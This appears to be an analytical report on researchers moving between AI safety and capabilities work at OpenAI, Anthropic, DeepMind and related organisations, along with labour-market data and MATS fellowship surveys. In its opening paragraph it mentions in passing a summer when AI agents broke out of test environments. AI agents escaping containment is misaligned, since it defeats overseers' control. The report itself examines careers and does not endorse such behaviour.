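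Of the 12 people in the table, six left in 2024, one in 2025 and five in 2026. The two clusters coincide with public crises, the first with the aftermath of the attempt to remove Altman and the second with the summer when AI agents broke out of test environments. Meta allegedly offered packages of $100 million in 2025. If such offers were pulling many well-known safety researchers into capabilities work, departures of that kind should have appeared that year, but the only person in the table who left in 2025 joined another safety team. However, people who leave for such offers are also the least likely to explain their reasons in public.

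### People whose posts are harder to classify

Fourteen other people had some connection with safety, but either their last job was not clearly safety work or public accounts do not describe it well enough to tell.

| Person | Former post | Left | Next post | Destination type | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI, governance lead | By 2024 | UK AI Security Institute | Government | None reported |
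| Cullen O'Keefe | OpenAI, policy research | By May 2024 | Institute for Law & AI | Nonprofit | None reported |
| Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett | Epoch AI, research on AI trends | 2025 | Founded Mechanize | Capabilities or product company | To speed up the automation of work |
| Daniel Gross | Safe Superintelligence, chief executive | Mid-2025 | Meta | Capabilities or product company | None reported |
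| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy, research on AI risk | October 2025 | Anthropic, Claude's character | A lab's alignment work | To help shape Claude's character |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic, post unclear | February 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness | A lab's safety team | None reported |
| Jimmy Ba | xAI, head of research and safety | By February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None reported |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, researcher | February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Advertising in ChatGPT |
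| Sandhini Agarwal | OpenAI, had led safety teams | July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None reported |
| Joshua Achiam | OpenAI, chief futurist | July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | No particular reason; the time felt right |
| Chloé Bakalar | OpenAI, head of ethics | August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None reported |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, researcher | September 2026 | Reportedly left the industry | Outside AI | Risk of human extinction |

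Of all the moves, Gross's comes closest to the feared pattern of competitive hiring pulling people from safety work into capabilities work. In 2025 he left Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that Sutskever co-founded to build superhuman AI safely, for Meta, which was recruiting heavily for a new superintelligence group. But Gross was an entrepreneur and investor who ran the start-up, not a safety researcher, and both companies want to build superintelligence. Anyone who counts that as capabilities work, whatever the company calls itself, would say he was already doing capabilities work before he moved.

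The three founders of Mechanize came from Epoch AI, whose forecasts are used by safety researchers, companies and investors. Mechanize aims to automate most human work, and it advances AI capabilities by building simulated environments in which agents can practise that work. The founders have argued publicly that full automation would make people far richer, so they may have moved because they disagreed with the safety field about what to hope for. They could also profit greatly if they are right, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives.

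Joe Carlsmith moved from a grantmaker to an AI lab. At Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), he had led a team that investigated beliefs about AI risk, including how soon powerful AI might arrive. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, and the written principles behind it. Shaping a model's values is alignment work if judged by its aim, but it is also part of making an appealing chatbot. Researchers who classify work by its aim would count his move as no loss to safety work, though the field has one fewer independent critic.

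Coverage of three people who left OpenAI in 2026 shows how loosely journalists use the word "safety". Chloé Bakalar was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, and Achiam's team had mostly explained OpenAI's mission. Scripps News introduced Zoë Hitzig among researchers who built "safety guardrails" but identified her only as a "former researcher". She objected that advertising based on what users confide to ChatGPT could give OpenAI a reason to manipulate them, but this concern about harm doesn't establish that preventing harm was her job.

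| Destination | Clear safety posts | Other posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or alignment work at a lab | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Nonprofit or government | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Capabilities or product company | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Outside AI | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 12 | 14 | 26 |

Among people who left clear safety posts and whose next job is known, seven stayed in safety work and one went to a capabilities or product company. Including people who left other posts lowers the ratio to 11 to 5. Four people account for almost all of that change, and three of them founded the same start-up. Moves within a company affect the ratio as much. Mądry and Quiñonero Candela both left clear safety posts for capabilities or product work at OpenAI, and adding them to the first group makes its ratio 7 to 3.

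### The reasons they gave

Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities and his team's shortage of computing power. Kahn's sources described the same shortage, so this reason is better supported than most. Leike is the only person in either table known to have cited a lack of computing power.

In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding Altman's return. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* examined a copy with 702 signatures, out of about 770 employees, and could not find Leike, Saunders, Kokotajlo or O'Keefe, who all left in 2024. They may have signed a later version, but their absence from a list that included most of their colleagues suggests that they had doubts about the leadership months before they left. A person's stated reason for leaving is more credible if they acted on it before resigning.

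By 2026 the complaints were more often about the whole industry. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much, and that this was "not about one particular company". He thought governments would not find the will to restrain AI development while nobody outside the labs could see how fast it was moving, and he wanted to show that independent checks on the labs were possible. This may explain why he didn't join a competitor, as Leike had. Someone who objects to competition itself has less reason to move to another lab than someone who objects to one lab's priorities.

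Engels gave similar reasons. He said he had enjoyed his work at Google DeepMind but saw a "terrifying chance" that AI would cause immense harm within five years, according to *‘We need more time’* (The Indian Express, 2026). At METR he planned to study how misalignment arises during training and whether current remedies are good enough.

Robinson objected to OpenAI's culture of fixing problems as they arise. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier models and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. In his essay, which Mint described in *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, he urged the company to draw on the expertise of older safety-critical fields. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reported that he compared the care he wanted to that taken at nuclear power plants and busy airports. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs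 to slow down. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, TheZvi noted that Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction, so he and Coxon disagree about how bad the danger is, though both resigned over safety.

Sharma gave a vaguer reason for leaving than the coverage implied. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* connected his resignation with Anthropic's defence work and its acceptance of money from authoritarian governments, but the passage it quoted mentions neither. Sharma wrote of pressures "to set aside what matters most", and said he had seen them in himself and in society as well as in the company. He also said he wanted to study poetry, which would take him out of AI.

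Brundage wanted to publish more freely, the same freedom for which Stern's biologists accepted lower salaries. Achiam said there was no particular cause. He had been thinking about leaving for a long time and thought he could work on AI safety from outside a frontier lab, as Expansión also reported in *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026). Heidecke and Vallone have no reported reason for leaving. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* sensibly warned readers against assuming that everyone leaving OpenAI's safety staff shared some disagreement with the company.

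The reasons people give for leaving may be sincere and still not explain why they left when others stayed. Benton wrote that many of his former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified of the systems they are building but feel trapped, because less conscientious people would take their places if they stopped. Before OpenAI dismissed her, Jasmine Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier-lab employees. Only a handful of people have resigned in protest, so something besides fear of AI must distinguish the few who leave, such as savings, a suitable opening elsewhere, or a different view of how much one person can change from inside.

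Pay does not appear among the reasons in either table, and some researchers were willing to give up a lot of money for the work or for the freedom to speak. Engels joined METR after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement although he expected to lose valuable shares. These two cases don't show how common such researchers are.

### Why protests are easier to see than better offers

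People who resign over safety often want the public to know. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that staff should object loudly to misconduct and sometimes quit and speak out, partly because companies fear that a bad reputation will make it harder to hire and keep talented people. A resignation statement can therefore be advocacy as well as explanation. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but insisted that the decision to speak was his alone. Such statements can still be true, but an author who hopes to change a company will naturally write about its faults and may leave out other reasons for leaving, such as a tiring commute or an attractive job offer.

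Publicity also leads other researchers to disclose that they have left. Coxon announced his resignation on 9 September 2026, and Hiscott and Hendrycks described the surge of public attention to AI risk over the following days. Benton, who had left Anthropic two weeks earlier and had meant to write about it at some point, did so on 11 September because of Coxon. Engels posted the next day, three weeks after leaving DeepMind. News readers would have seen three safety resignations in four days, although two had happened in August. Without the surge of attention, the only public sign of those two might have been a changed job title.

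Journalists then group together the researchers who left over safety concerns. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) followed the news about Benton with a list of others who had quit for that reason, so the list leaves out anyone who left for a higher salary.

Researchers who leave safety work for money have an incentive not to say so. Admitting it would disappoint former colleagues and embarrass the new employer, and they can nearly always give another true reason. When Weng left OpenAI, she wrote that after seven years she felt ready to reset and explore something new. That may be the whole truth, but someone with a very large offer could have written the same sentence, so neutral statements like hers are not evidence for or against pay as a motive.

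Some researchers also leave in protest without saying so publicly, and OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged public criticism until 2024. Adler left in late 2024 but did not publicly describe his alarm until early 2025. Part of the growth in outspoken resignations between 2024 and 2026 could therefore be due to people having less to lose by speaking, rather than more people leaving in protest.

Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 of OpenAI's 30 or so AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, which gives a rough idea of how many people the tables miss. Only three people in the table of clear safety posts had left OpenAI by then: Saunders, Leike and Kokotajlo himself. If his figure is right and he counted all three, the table contains about a fifth of that group. The rules on dismissals and capabilities careers exclude a few of the others, but most were left out because they attracted less attention.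 The ratio of 7 to 1 would become 18 to 1 if the other 11 had all gone to safety jobs, or 7 to 12 if they had all gone to capabilities work.

The ratio is just as sensitive to differences in how likely each kind of move is to become known. If a move into capabilities work were only a fifth as likely to become known as a move to another safety job, the one known case would represent five, and the real ratio would be 7 to 5.

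| How likely a capabilities move is to become known, compared with a safety move | Implied ratio, safety to capabilities | Share going to capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 7 to 1 | 13% |
| Half as likely | 7 to 2 | 22% |
| One-fifth as likely | 7 to 5 | 42% |
| One-tenth as likely | 7 to 10 | 59% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. For senior people, the first or second row seems plausible, because reporters follow the careers of people like Weng or Gross. For a junior engineer who moves from an alignment team to a pretraining team at a rival lab, even one-tenth may be too high. Most of the 12 had led a team or a major project, so the table is more informative about leaders than about the much larger number of people who worked for them.

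A fairer sample would begin with names recorded before anyone left. OpenAI and its competitors credit dozens of contributors in their safety papers and reports. Someone could look up what every contributor to the labs' 2023 safety papers does now, and ask those who had moved what other offers they had received. People who left quietly would then be as likely to appear in the results as people who wrote an essay about leaving.

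## Moves from capabilities work to safety-focused employers

People who had helped make AI more capable founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and LawZero, all of which give safety as their purpose. Engineers have also been far more likely to leave OpenAI and Google DeepMind for Anthropic than to move the other way. These moves are the best-known evidence against a one-way drain from safety into capabilities. In most cases, though, it is clearer that people changed employers than that they changed the kind of work they did, and Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence both set out to build very powerful AI themselves.

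### The group that founded Anthropic

Between December 2020 and February 2021, a group of senior staff left OpenAI to found Anthropic. *Pathways to AGI* names eight of them. Some of the eight had done central work on GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, which the company had published months earlier.

| Founder | Role at OpenAI | Kind of work there |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice-president of research | Mostly capabilities |
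| Tom Brown | Lead author of the GPT-3 paper | Capabilities |
| Jared Kaplan | Research on scaling laws | Capabilities |
| Sam McCandlish | Research, including on scaling laws | Capabilities |
| Ben Mann | Engineer | Probably capabilities |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability research | Safety |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice-president of safety and policy | Managing safety and policy staff |
| Jack Clark | Head of policy | Policy |

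Scaling laws describe how a language model's errors fall predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). They help companies decide how large a model to train. Safety researchers can also use them to forecast what future models will do, but developers have mainly used them to build bigger models.

*Pathways to AGI* attributes all the departures to disagreement with OpenAI's approach to safety. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, similarly wrote that Anthropic's founders were reportedly worried about OpenAI scaling up its technology quickly without enough safeguards. Dario Amodei said in a 2023 interview that the group had believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that scaling alone would not make them safe. So the founders objected to how OpenAI was building large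 models, and they planned to build their own.

Pay does not appear among these reasons. Investors valued Anthropic at $170 billion by 2025, which made founding it extremely lucrative, but nobody could have counted on that in 2021.

At Anthropic, Olah continued his interpretability research. In 2022 the company published a safety method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written set of principles. Kaplan's scaling laws also became the basis of Anthropic's strategy for training its Claude models. *Pathways to AGI* argues that Claude's success sped up the commercial race that the founders had partly hoped to moderate. An engineer who trained large models at OpenAI in 2020 and at Anthropic in 2022 did much the same work at both, although the companies had different intentions.

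### John Schulman

John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, stayed for almost nine years and led its post-training work. *Pathways to AGI* calls him the main architect of reinforcement learning from human feedback, though Christiano and other alignment researchers also did much to develop it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) writes in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* that Schulman played a key role in launching ChatGPT.

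In August 2024 Schulman joined Anthropic, saying he wanted "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. Unlike Leike three months earlier, he did not criticise OpenAI, and he wrote that he was confident his old teams would thrive without him. By his own account, Anthropic's work attracted him, and nothing he said suggests that he left because of problems at OpenAI.

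Schulman left Anthropic after about six months. In February 2025 he became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had founded with about 20 former OpenAI colleagues. According to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*, its first product, Tinker, helps developers adapt language models to their own purposes. That is capabilities or product work, although a chief scientist may also do alignment research. As with Mądry, a count would classify Schulman differently depending on the year.

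*Pathways to AGI* takes Schulman's short stay at Anthropic as a sign that the company attracts researchers who care about safety but struggles to keep them once commercial pressure grows. One departure can't support that conclusion. Schulman may have just wanted to build a new company with people he knew, and staff have generally stayed longer at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

### Ilya Sutskever

Ilya Sutskever worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, before he co-founded OpenAI. As chief scientist he helped shape GPT-2 and GPT-3. In July 2023 he and Leike began leading the Superalignment team.

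This was the clearest turn from capabilities to safety in Sutskever's career, and he made it without changing his employer or his title. It is hard to know how complete the change was, because he remained chief scientist of a company that was training larger models. It was also brief, because he stopped coming to work after the attempt to remove Altman that November, four months after OpenAI announced the team.

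Sutskever resigned in May 2024 and soon co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build AI much more intelligent than people and to make it safe before selling anything. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, wrote that Sutskever had said the company might not release a product until it found a fundamentally better way to make powerful models safe and controllable. By January 2026 it had released no model and had revealed almost nothing about what it was building, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its research is about safety. If the company succeeds, its staff will have done capabilities work as well as safety work, because they will have built one of the most capable AI systems in the world.

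Safe Superintelligence's recruiting also provides rare evidence of money keeping people from joining a safety-focused employer. Nolan relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI had offered staff retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and additional equity worth $20 million or more, to stop them from joining Sutskever. Records of departures would not include anyone who stayed because of these offers. But those people may have been capabilities researchers who would have done similar research at the start-up, so the offers do not show that safety work lost anyone.

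### LawZero, nonprofits and government

Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for research on the neural networks behind modern AI. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to develop AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Such AI could help people check whether an AI agent's planned action is dangerous.

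Bengio is an important gain for safety because few researchers have done more to make AI capable. But no safety employer hired him away from a frontier lab. He came from a university, and he had already turned to safety in 2023, two years before LawZero existed. His career shows that a very senior scientist can redirect their work after a change of mind.

Some less famous researchers also later joined nonprofits or government institutes after working on capabilities. Geoffrey Irving contributed to TensorFlow, Google's software for building AI models, before leading alignment research at OpenAI. He later worked at DeepMind and then became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Jacob Hilton developed more efficient reinforcement learning methods at OpenAI, where he also helped create the TruthfulQA benchmark. He is now at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical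 alignment research.

Both men started safety research before they joined their current employers. Someone who looked only at Hilton's employers would date his switch to safety research to the year he left OpenAI, and would have missed it if he had stayed.

### SignalFire's figures

The most quoted figures on moves between AI labs come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. Its software tracks more than 650 million people, and the firm uses it to help the companies it invests in find staff. In its annual report on technology jobs, SignalFire (2025) found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. The last column of the table comes from a later SignalFire study of engineers, as reported by OODA Loop, a technology news site.

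| Company | Staff still there after two years | Engineers leaving for Anthropic, for each one coming from it | Engineers hired for each one lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Not applicable | 2.68 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | Nearly 11 | 1.17 (all of Google) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 8 | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | Not given | 2.07 |

SignalFire calculated the retention rates from the dates people listed on their public LinkedIn profiles. For each company, it took employees who had joined at least two years earlier and found the share still there after two years. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, they joined between 2021 and early 2023. Nolan described them as people hired in the previous two years, which would include some who had only just arrived. If people left at a steady rate, about 11% of Anthropic's recruits and about 18% of OpenAI's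 left each year.

DeepMind's retention rate was almost the same as Anthropic's even though DeepMind is not a safety-focused lab, so Anthropic's mission may not explain its rate. But DeepMind may have had other ways to keep people. Nolan wrote that it reportedly barred some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months after leaving. Anthropic was also tiny in 2021, and its first recruits had chosen to join a company that few people had heard of. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) warned that small staffs and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to judge.

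The switching ratios are even harder to interpret, because SignalFire did not publish the number of moves behind them. A ratio of 8 to 1 could come from 80 engineers moving in one direction and 10 in the other, or from 8 and 1. SignalFire also did not say whether it had adjusted for company size. Suppose one lab has 2,000 engineers and another has 500, and 2% of each group moves to the other lab in a year. Then 40 people go to the smaller lab and 10 to the larger one, a ratio of 4 to 1, although engineers at both labs are equally likely to switch. SignalFire noted that some of Anthropic's advantage over DeepMind was to be expected, since DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving team.

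The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, listed the labs' main sources of recruits, which allows a partial check of SignalFire's ratios. It ranked Google, and often Google DeepMind, as Anthropic's most common source, followed by Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and the data software company Databricks. Anthropic is not on OpenAI's or DeepMind's list. These lists fit the direction of SignalFire's ratios. But OpenAI is not on Anthropic's list either, so the 8 to 1 ratio may describe fewer people than Anthropic hired from Databricks.

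OpenAI also hired more than two engineers for each one it lost, so departures to Anthropic did not shrink its engineering staff. In SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge*, the companies that set the standard for keeping engineers were Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, none of which gives safety as its purpose.

The ratios describe the market before Meta's recruiting drive in the summer of 2025, and some recent moves have gone the other way. In November 2026 Cat Wu left Anthropic, where she had led product work on Claude Code, for OpenAI. TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* counted her among three important people who had left Claude Code within two weeks. Sina's *Anthropic又一骨干投奔OpenAI，首位增长营销员工也走了* (2026) reported that Austin Lau, one of Anthropic's first marketing employees, had also gone to OpenAI. Neither had a safety job, so a count of moves between the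 two companies would include people who were not leaving safety work.

### A much larger dataset without the labs

Academic researchers have studied far more moves than SignalFire published. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (October 2026) uses about 535 million job records from 58 countries to trace people who left AI jobs at one company for another between 2010 and 2022. It identifies AI jobs by searching job titles and descriptions for 213 AI-related terms.

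The study found that a few companies were taking a growing share of the AI workers who changed jobs. The top tenth of hiring firms received 56% of the moves in 2010 and 73% in 2022. Yet in an average year, about 27% of the most central American firms in the AI network dropped out of the leading group, compared with fewer than 10% in the network for other workers. So a newcomer can quickly become a major destination for AI staff, as Anthropic later did.

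The study cannot test whether people move towards safety-focused employers, because it includes only publicly traded companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private during the study period. The researchers also treated each parent company as a single firm, so a move from Google's search business to DeepMind would not count as a move. The study period ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

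### Whether safety-minded staff gather outside OpenAI

*Pathways to AGI*, published in May 2026, makes a stronger claim than either dataset can support. It maps about 60 prominent people and 40 organisations. It concludes that people interested in safety research tend to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded people stay or return. It argues that this gathers safety expertise outside the largest lab.

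The careers of Leike, Olah and Sutskever, among others, fit the pattern. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz fit its other half. They left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab and returned together in January 2026 to work under OpenAI's head of products. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the recent departures from Thinking Machines "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". This is one person's account, and the start-up's access to computing power may also have mattered.

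However, it is easy to classify people as safety-minded because they joined Anthropic, which makes the finding that safety-minded people join Anthropic true by definition. A fair test would classify people by what they had published or worked on before they moved. The sample also consists mostly of leaders, and moves since May have made the pattern less clear. Mądry, for example, announced his return to OpenAI in October, citing safety as a priority.

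Even if the claim is right, it mostly concerns safety staff who changed employers, and those moves don't change the number of people working on safety.

### What a new employer reveals about the work

The employer-to-employer figures have the same limitation on a larger scale. Suppose 80 engineers move from OpenAI to Anthropic and 10 move the other way, the ratio SignalFire found. Suppose 10 of the 80 worked on safety at OpenAI, and the 10 who move to OpenAI keep doing the same kind of work. The gain to safety then depends entirely on what the 80 do at Anthropic.

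| Safety workers among the 80, before the move | Safety workers among the 80, after the move | Net gain to safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | −5 |

All three rows have the same switching ratio, but in the last row the move to a safety-focused lab leaves the field with five fewer people. Such a loss is plausible because Anthropic advertises well-paid pretraining jobs that would suit an alignment researcher with the right engineering skills.

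Engineers also had many reasons unrelated to safety to choose Anthropic. SignalFire mentioned its flexible working arrangements, clear career paths, the independence it gives researchers, and Claude's popularity among developers. Nolan suggested that Anthropic's commitment to safety had also attracted some top engineers, and gave Leike as an example. In the same passage, Nolan mentioned two former Google researchers, Niki Parmar and Neil Houlsby, but didn't say why they joined or what their new duties were.

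As the labs grow, a smaller share of their recruits are researchers. SignalFire (2026) found that recruiting and personnel staff made up 9.2% of employees at six frontier labs, finance staff 5.1% and lawyers 2.3%. Together, these groups make up one in six employees, and they do neither safety nor capabilities research. SignalFire concluded that the labs increasingly resemble other large technology companies.

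### Does it matter who employs a capabilities engineer?

A defender of these moves can reply that what capabilities staff build depends on their employer's priorities. An engineer who trains models may do more for safety at a careful company than in the same job at a careless one. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's capabilities staff spent a month on safety work, repairing the company's training environments, because their employer decided they should.

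How a finished model is used can also depend on the company that built it. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access to Claude and threatened to exclude Anthropic from federal contracts. Anthropic refused, while OpenAI accepted a deal with the Pentagon. *Pathways to AGI* leaves open whether Anthropic acted from conviction, to improve its image or to get better terms. Whatever the company's motive, its refusal affected how the model its engineers had built would be used.

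OpenAI's job advertisements also seem to show its priorities changing. OODA Loop reports that Lightcast, a company that analyses job advertisements, found that general research roles fell from 23% of OpenAI's postings in 2021 to 4.4% in 2024. A former employee said that people there who liked research were "being forced to do product". But the number of research jobs advertised could still have risen if total postings grew. If OpenAI had advertised 100 jobs in 2021 and 1,000 in 2024, research jobs would have risen from 23 to 44. The figures also cover general research, not safety research specifically.

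The reply is strongest for decisions that go against a company's commercial interest, because a rival would be least likely to copy them. It is weaker for the everyday work of making a model better at writing software, because Anthropic and OpenAI both sell models that do this. Anthropic also answers to investors, including Amazon, which committed up to $8 billion in 2023 and 2024 and will want a return.

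The central disagreement is about how a careful company at the frontier affects its rivals. If it shows them that they can adopt safeguards and still compete, a capabilities engineer who joins it may reduce the overall danger. If its models mainly push rivals to move faster, the same engineer may increase the danger, as *Pathways to AGI* says Anthropic's success did. Counting the people who switch employers doesn't show which effect is larger.

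### A strict and a loose reading

A move from capabilities to safety can be defined strictly, as a change in the main aim of a person's own work, or loosely, as leaving capabilities work for a team or employer whose stated purpose is safety.

| Move | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish and Mann to Anthropic | Not established, since Anthropic trained large models too | Yes |
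| Olah and Daniela Amodei to Anthropic | No, they already worked in safety | No |
| Sutskever to Superalignment | Yes, at least in part | Yes |
| Sutskever to Safe Superintelligence | Unclear | Yes |
| Schulman to Anthropic | Yes, by his stated aim | Yes |
| Irving and Hilton into alignment research | Yes | Yes |
| Bengio into safety research and then LawZero | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers in SignalFire's ratios | Unknown | Yes, if they had worked on capabilities |

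Five named people meet the strict test: Sutskever, Schulman, Irving, Hilton and Bengio. Schulman has since joined a company that sells AI tools, and Sutskever's current work is not public. The loose reading adds five of Anthropic's founders and an unknown number of engineers, perhaps hundreds. Subtracting any of these totals from the number of people who left safety work would not give a net flow. The five named people were included because they moved towards safety, and a search for well-known people who moved the other way would produce a different list.

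## Whether safety experience serves as a credential for capabilities jobs

Most former safety fellows still work in safety, so a fellowship is unlikely to serve mainly as a credential for capabilities jobs. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* counts public profiles from nine fellowships and reports that around 80% of alumni were still in the field. Estimates for MATS suggest that 2% to 10% of its alumni work on capabilities. Safety experience may still help the minority who want capabilities jobs to get them, and some people may apply for fellowships partly because they hope for such a job. But nobody seems to have tested whether capabilities recruiters prefer applicants with a safety background.

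### Skill, signal and contacts

A safety post can teach someone a skill, such as how to train a language model with reinforcement learning, and introduce them to people who later hire or recommend them. It can also work as a signal. A signal is something that able people can get more easily than others, so employers treat it as evidence of ability they can't observe directly. A signal can help someone get a job even if earning it taught them nothing.

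Suppose 1,000 people look alike on paper and 200 of them are excellent. A fellowship admits 10% of the excellent ones and 2% of the rest, which makes 20 + 16 = 36 fellows. A recruiter who picks one of the 1,000 at random has a 20% chance of getting someone excellent. Picking a fellow at random raises the chance to 20 out of 36, or 56%, even if the fellowship taught them nothing.

How much recruiters can learn from a fellowship depends on how well it selects its fellows. MATS (2026) compared applications from several cohorts with the ratings that mentors later gave fellows. Scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, helped predict who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. The application data as a whole explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. However, mentors rated only people who had got in, and a test can be good at screening out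 weak programmers without ranking the strong ones well. A recruiter can probably infer from a place at MATS that someone met a high standard, but can infer little about how they compare with other fellows.

If people valued safety experience mainly as a signal, many would leave safety for capabilities teams before they had learned much, and recruiters would care more about how selective a fellowship is than about what fellows do there. Early departures alone would be weak evidence, because people also leave early when they dislike the research or decide that the danger is exaggerated.

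MATS could run a better test by comparing the later careers of the people it accepted for summer 2026 with those of the about 63 applicants it put on a waiting list. This would give a rough idea of how a place affects people of similar ability. Miserocchi and colleagues made a similar comparison between people whose papers were accepted and people whose papers were rejected. To isolate the effect of the credential, MATS could look at people who turned down an offer, since they can mention the offer to recruiters but got no training or contacts from the program. There may be too few of them to learn much.

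### What alumni think they gained

In its 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. The table shows the answers of the 106 alumni in the analysis, some of whom gave more than one.

| Benefit | Respondents | Share of the 106 |
|---|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 | 30% |
| Stronger résumé | 30 | 28% |
| Professional connections | 24 | 23% |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 | 20% |
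| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 | 12% |
| Other | 6 | 6% |

Skill narrowly comes first in the table, but MATS says in its commentary on these figures that connections and résumés dominate and that alumni name skill less often. MATS repeats this in *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. The commentary might make sense if one groups résumé, connections and references together, which gives 75 mentions. However, one person could have made three of those mentions, so they could come from anywhere between 30 and 75 people.

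Alumni also cited skills most often in MATS's 2024 survey. About 39 of the 72 respondents had got past the first round of a job application. Asked how the programme had helped them in these applications, about 49% said it had increased their skills and 38% said it had given them "legible career capital", meaning achievements an employer can easily recognise. For 8% it had made no difference. Through the programme, 63% of alumni had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser.

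These answers are good evidence that alumni think MATS helped their careers, though satisfied alumni were probably more likely to respond. We can't tell from them which careers it helped, because a stronger résumé is useful for applying to METR or to a pretraining team, and neither survey linked the benefits people named to the jobs they took. People who care about their résumés can also use them to stay in safety. One respondent to the 2024 survey, who was about to join an alignment team at Anthropic, listed career capital and savings among the reasons.

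Some fellows might have become better candidates for capabilities jobs if they had not joined MATS. A former machine learning engineer thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. MATS paid $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and 30% of alumni surveyed said they would have taken part without pay. They may have loved the research or seen the programme as an investment in their careers.

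### Are fellowships attracting people who want the credential?

Places in safety programmes impress employers more as they become harder to get, which could attract applicants who care little about safety. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*. Another commenter claimed that by the end of a recent programme, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. A researcher who had attended two cohorts called this "sadly somewhat true", but thought most fellows were very concerned about the danger. The researcher suggested that MATS describe the danger more bluntly, to put off people who want the programme on their CV to help them get a well-paid lab job. The MATS call for summer 2026 applicants begins with "Launch your career".

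The MATS side of the discussion replied that coding scores and mentors' ratings had kept rising, but MATS's later analysis gives little support to this claim. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four recent cohorts, and coding scores did not predict ratings. These figures count against a steep decline in quality, unless mentors had lowered their standards or begun to look for different things. Several people in the discussion thought more mentors now wanted skilled programmers and fewer wanted people who think hard about the risks.

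One direct but dated measure of motives comes from the winter of 2023–24, when mentors rated how committed each fellow was to reducing AI risk. A 5 out of 10 meant the fellow was partly motivated by it but might switch focus entirely if it became too inconvenient. Mentors gave 85% of fellows a 6 or more, so the other 15% might have been open to leaving. Among those rated 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a frontier lab, compared with 27% of the others. Lab mentors may attract more career-minded fellows or judge more strictly. A critic objected that mentors who work at labs have themselves taken the path that the ratings are supposed to detect.

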